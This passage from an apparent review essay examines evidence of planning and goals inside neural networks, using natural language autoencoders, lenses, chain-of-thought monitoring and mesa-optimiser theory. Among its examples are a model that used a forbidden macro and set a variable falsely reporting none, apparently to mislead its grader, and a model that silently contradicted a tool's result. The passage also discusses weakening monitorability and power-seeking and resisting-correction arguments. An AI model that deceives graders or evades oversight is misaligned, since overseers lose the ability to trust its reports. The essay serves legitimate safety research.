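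These descriptions have led researchers to causes they hadn't expected. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote in it, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a non-native English speaker. This prompted the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. This is good evidence for the method because the training data are independent of the descriptions.

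In another case, the timing of the descriptions helped distinguish planned from unplanned deception. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like a decision to mislead the user about the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. They also suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

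This conclusion depends partly on finding no mention of deception before the answer, which is weak evidence with such methods. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied a related tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It found that these tools can consistently fail to report particular concepts, even when the activations contain that information.

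Natural language autoencoders also invent details. Their descriptions are more reliable about general themes than about specifics, and claims that recur at several tokens are more often true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what it was going to do.

The training creates two further problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that both copies first learn from summaries of the text before each activation, which prepares them to report what the model has read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the describing copy shares the original model's expectations, which makes it hard to tell those expectations from what the activations contain.

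Shared expectations are an especially serious problem in studies of planning. If a model tends to write "rabbit", a copy of it could describe a plan to write "rabbit" before the original had formed one.

The Jacobian lens, which found the planned rhyme "fight", ranks the words in the model's vocabulary instead of writing free descriptions. It therefore can't invent a story in the same way, but it can miss a plan that no single word expresses. Its readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A reader who already knows the ending will find it easier to pick out the relevant word from a long list. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues more generally that people can easily read too much into such results after the fact.

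An empty lens reading isn't evidence that the model lacks the information, as one experiment shows. To continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track the length of the current line so that it can break the line in the right place. The model did this well, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Using the lens's directions to change counts in the forties to counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the count instead, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same edit changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore tracked line length in a form the lens couldn't show.

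These methods work on large language models, so researchers are no longer limited to small networks or convenient layouts. The methods can also suggest an answer that nobody supplied. But selection is still a problem, because the evidence on planning in these newer studies comes mostly from single couplets where researchers expected a planned rhyme.

### Plans in writing

Current language models do much of their planning in text. A reasoning model usually writes out a chain of thought before it answers a hard question or acts, and it may list options, follow one and backtrack if that option fails. Every written token gives the model another forward pass, which is why models that failed to learn deep star graphs in a single pass could learn much deeper ones once they wrote out the path.

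A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is easier to examine than its activations. AISI says that agents use this text to plan their actions, and developers often have another model check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs.

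Experiments on single passes cover what the model works out without writing it down. In open models, researchers have confirmed plans only a few words ahead, but a single pass can still include several steps of calculation. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 represented 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers. Activation patching confirmed that the intermediate values affected the output at about the depths where the lens showed them.

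This is multi-step reasoning, not planning, because the model isn't choosing among future actions. But it suggests how a model could keep the outline of a plan in its text and work out the next few steps in its activations, without writing them. Such a plan could extend much further than one worked out in a single forward pass.

Models also seem to be doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are, not how long the model reasons internally, and a model may recognise a shortcut where a student works through every step. But the jump is large enough that the depth limits measured in smaller or older models may not hold for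 the newest ones. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Looking for an unknown plan

No published method can yet reliably detect an unwritten plan in a frontier model unless researchers already know what to look for. Natural language autoencoders come closest, because their output can point to a possible plan, which researchers then test by intervention.

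One example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, where the instructions for one task prohibited macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). The model used a macro anyway and set a variable at the top of its script to indicate that it had used none. According to the descriptions of its activations, the variable was meant to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

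If the description is right and the model hadn't already drafted the macro, it was preparing to hide something it hadn't written yet, which would be a more consequential kind of look-ahead than planning a rhyme. But the false statement was suspicious by itself, and a copy of the model might have inferred the motive from the code. To show that the early representation was a plan, researchers would have to change it before the model wrote the variable and see whether both the variable and the later code changed.

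Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a partly blind test, in which AI agents investigated a model trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the descriptions found the root cause more often than agents using other tools, and some succeeded without seeing the training data. But the agents were looking for a lasting tendency in the model, which is easier to find than a plan that exists for only part of one answer.

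A similar test could work for plans. Researchers could secretly train several copies of a model to end their couplets with unusual words that nothing in the prompt suggests, and leave other copies unchanged. Investigators who didn't know which copies had been trained would then try to identify each couplet's last word from the activations at the line break. An autoencoder made from the original model couldn't produce these words just by predicting what the original model would write, and the unchanged copies would show how often it reported plans that weren't there.

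## Do these networks have goals that could be found or changed?

The experiments so far mostly test whether and how networks plan. Arguments that AI could be dangerous also depend on what a system plans for. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that capable systems that plan would by default have a reason to seek power, because more computing power or protection from being switched off would help with almost any objective. Such a system would also have a reason to resist correction if its objective were wrong.

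Carlsmith applies this argument only to systems with three properties:

- advanced capabilities, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion
- agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to work out plans that serve the system's objectives, then carrying them out
- strategic awareness, which means that this model is good enough to show what would follow if the system gained or kept power over people and its surroundings

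Evidence of look-ahead is relevant only to agentic planning. Carlsmith considers the Go program AlphaGo an agentic planner but not strategically aware, because its models cover only the Go board.

The standard for agentic planning is fairly loose. A system doesn't need an explicit objective function, but it must choose actions in a way close enough to planning that people can predict its behavior by treating it as a planner. Even so, a system's outputs don't always show whether it meets this standard. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, represents the long-term consequences of its actions or just executes complex strategies.

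### An objective inside the network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set a stricter standard. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function, and if the system represents that function explicitly. In the simplest case,

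*choice = the option x, among those considered, with the highest O(x)*

where *O* is the objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimiser, because the only search took place in the mind of the person who designed it. Training is an optimiser too, since it searches for weights that score well. If it produces a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and *O* is its mesa-objective.

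Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, so it may differ from the training objective. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It would earn the same reward in training whether its objective was "reach a door" or "reach something red". In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, however, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to the furniture.

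Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective. They call the assumption reasonable but acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

### Redirecting a search

If a network did contain a search and a separate objective, researchers might be able to replace the objective and keep the search. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the network's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then find the search process and rewire it to aim at that concept.

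The proposal assumes that the network has learned a usable version of the concept and a general-purpose search that accepts different goals. If both assumptions hold, it removes the problem of a mismatched mesa-objective. It doesn't help people choose the right target, and its author would not trust it with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

The main objection in the comments is that efficient search depends on knowledge tied to a particular goal. A system limited to 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans, so most of its work is deciding which plans to consider. One commenter imagines redirecting Stockfish to maximise the number of pawns it ever has. The search procedure would still run, but its rules for judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

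The author replies that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring walls, is a helpful estimate wherever the goal is. This is a good answer when the destination changes, but it is less convincing when what counts as success changes, as in the pawn example.

### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, say their Sokoban agent shows that agentic mesa-optimisers exist, and in their conference talk they call it a concrete example of one. They point to its planning process and the strength of its path channels, which they compare to a value function.

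The researchers also argue that this learned value differs from the training reward, because it does not depend on route length, while the reward includes a penalty for every step. The agent prefers short routes only because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

The agent fits the looser definition in their paper, which requires only that a system has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning, but it is a borderline case under Hubinger's definition. Two routes for a box can be active at once until one suppresses the other, so the agent does choose between candidates. This is small-scale search, but the agent compares directions on a square rather than complete solutions.

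The explicit objective is harder to find. The network has a separate component that forecasts future reward, and the researchers think it probably does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. But this forecast is an output, like the move itself. The network chooses between routes earlier, through competition between the activations that store them. The mismatch with the training reward doesn't establish whether the network has an explicit objective, because a rule of thumb would also depart from the reward in some situations.

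The network seems to represent where boxes should go, but nobody has found a representation of the goal of putting them there. This affects what researchers could redirect. The agent builds routes backward from target squares, so a false target signal on another square might well make it push a box there. Making it keep boxes away from targets would probably require changing the weights that make it treat targets as destinations.

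### Leela and the aim of winning

Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that Leela has a search that could be redirected, and therefore considers the look-ahead results only mildly useful for AI safety. Any search in Leela would be specific to chess and full of rules of thumb, and it could work without representing the aim of winning anywhere. The team did not look for a search that could be redirected, so Jenner's doubt is a judgement rather than an experimental result.

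Leela's training makes the judgement plausible. Its move probabilities were trained to match the choices of an external search that was already optimizing for wins, so Leela could have learned only what good moves look like, without learning the objective itself.

Leela's forecast of the game's result is a poor candidate for an internal objective, though it is the obvious one. In nearly all of the forgotten puzzles, Leela plays a move with a worse forecast than the winning move. This doesn't rule out an objective, because a mesa-optimiser can make mistakes.

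Sandmann and colleagues' steering experiment shows that researchers can change Leela's playing preferences without finding an objective. Subtracting one direction made its play bolder, and it solved more puzzles. But there is no reason to think the same method could make Leela pursue something other than good chess.

### Moving the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals more directly. They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that another group had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes ignores it and heads for the top right.

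The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. Straight-line distance would not affect an agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly, so the network may partly be reacting to cheese that looks close.

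About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels are most active near the cheese's position. To test whether these channels affected the network's moves, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, along with some other information.

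The researchers then took the cheese out of the maze and set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a position they chose. The network often went there. They measured success by the probability of each correct step along the direct path:

*path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)*

On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, a network with these scores would have only a 1.3% or 2.6% chance, respectively, of making every step correctly, but it could still arrive after a detour, so the scores are not the shares of attempts that succeeded. Scores also varied widely between squares, since it was much harder to steer the network towards places far from its usual route to the corner.

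Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

The channels that Mini and colleagues call goal representations seem better described as representations of target location, because editing them changes where the network acts as if there were cheese but not its tendency to approach cheese. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference often made the network behave as if the cheese were hidden, but adding it did not make the network seek cheese more. If the difference represented how strongly the network tends to approach cheese, adding it should have had some effect. The difference also transferred to other mazes only when their cheese was within about two squares of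 the original position.

The pull towards the top right could be a second goal, as the researchers believe, or a habit of moving up and right that always led to reward in training. They could strengthen the pull by adding a similar vector, but couldn't weaken it by subtracting that vector. None of the experiments tested whether the network looks ahead, so it may not be an optimiser. Yet it can find its way through an unfamiliar maze to the wrong place, which is the kind of failure that Hubinger and colleagues worried about. This is a good reason to take their footnote seriously and not to treat the absence of search as proof of safety.

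A language model can also represent a target location internally. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on a model moving through a grid towards a goal. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. After the model reasoned, its activations contained less information about the map and more about the next move. The probes show that the model tracks the goal the task gave it, but not what it would pursue without one.

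### The bag of heuristics

Many researchers suspect that networks contain no objectives or searches, only a large collection of rules of thumb. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post, deliberately states a strong version of this view. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the training data, such as "if there are dog ears and a dog's snout, raise the score for *dog*". In this view, each layer contains many heuristics, later layers use their results, and the network handles new situations by combining them in new ways.

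*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* provides some of the best evidence. It traced how language models do basic arithmetic, a task with well-known exact procedures. It found a small set of important neurons that each recognise a pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it. According to *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, one of them responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Several such neurons together can narrow down the answer without any of them calculating it. If language models do arithmetic this way, it is reasonable to expect something similar in chess, where no short exact procedure exists.

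The view is compatible with networks that plan, since the post allows for search built out of heuristics. The Sokoban agent could be an example, because each of its kernels applies a simple rule to neighbouring squares. But this flexibility is also a weakness because, as the post admits, almost any computation breaks down into simple functions if the bag is large enough. A commenter adds that we learn very little about what a computer is doing from the fact that it consists entirely of logic gates. The evidence is also skewed towards simple rules, because researchers can find them more easily than complicated structures.

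The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whom the post quotes, offers a more useful version. He expected the heuristics of more powerful systems to become more general, but not to separate naturally into an objective function, a world model and a search. Evidence could contradict this claim, but so far it supports it fairly well. In the Sokoban agent, the same activations store the plan and determine which route is chosen, and the same kernels extend and prune routes. Researchers can recognise parts of a planner, but they can't remove one and replace it.

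The Sokoban agent is a counterexample to the claim that trained networks have only shallow heuristics, which link the present situation directly to an action. It builds a route from moves it has not yet made, and a wall far along the route can change its first push. It learned to do this from ordinary rewards. One clear case, even from a small puzzle game, is enough to refute a claim about all trained networks, but it can't show how common such planning is.

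### What a Sokoban planner lacks

The Sokoban agent's model of the world consists of walls, boxes, targets and its own character. As far as anyone knows, it doesn't represent the computer it runs on, the people who train it or the possibility of being switched off, and its moves couldn't affect any of these. Better planning would improve its play without bringing it closer to strategic awareness.

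One of Carlsmith's test questions for strategic awareness is whether a system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power. The Sokoban agent gets more computation by walking in circles, but training could have reinforced this pacing simply because it led to more reward, without the agent representing computation at all. Behaviour that gains a resource is therefore weak evidence that a system understands the resource's value.

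Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about computers, companies and people, and can describe what would happen if someone shut them down. Carlsmith also requires a system to use such knowledge in making its own plans, so a model that merely writes a business plan on request does not qualify. The plans that researchers have confirmed in language models' activations are mostly about the next few words.

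However, Carlsmith's definition does not require a plan to stay inside the activations. An agent that writes out a plan, draws on its knowledge of the world and carries the plan out could count as both an agentic planner and strategically aware, even if it never looks more than a few words ahead in a single forward pass. To find such an agent's objective, researchers would have to work out whether the aims it writes down determine what it does.
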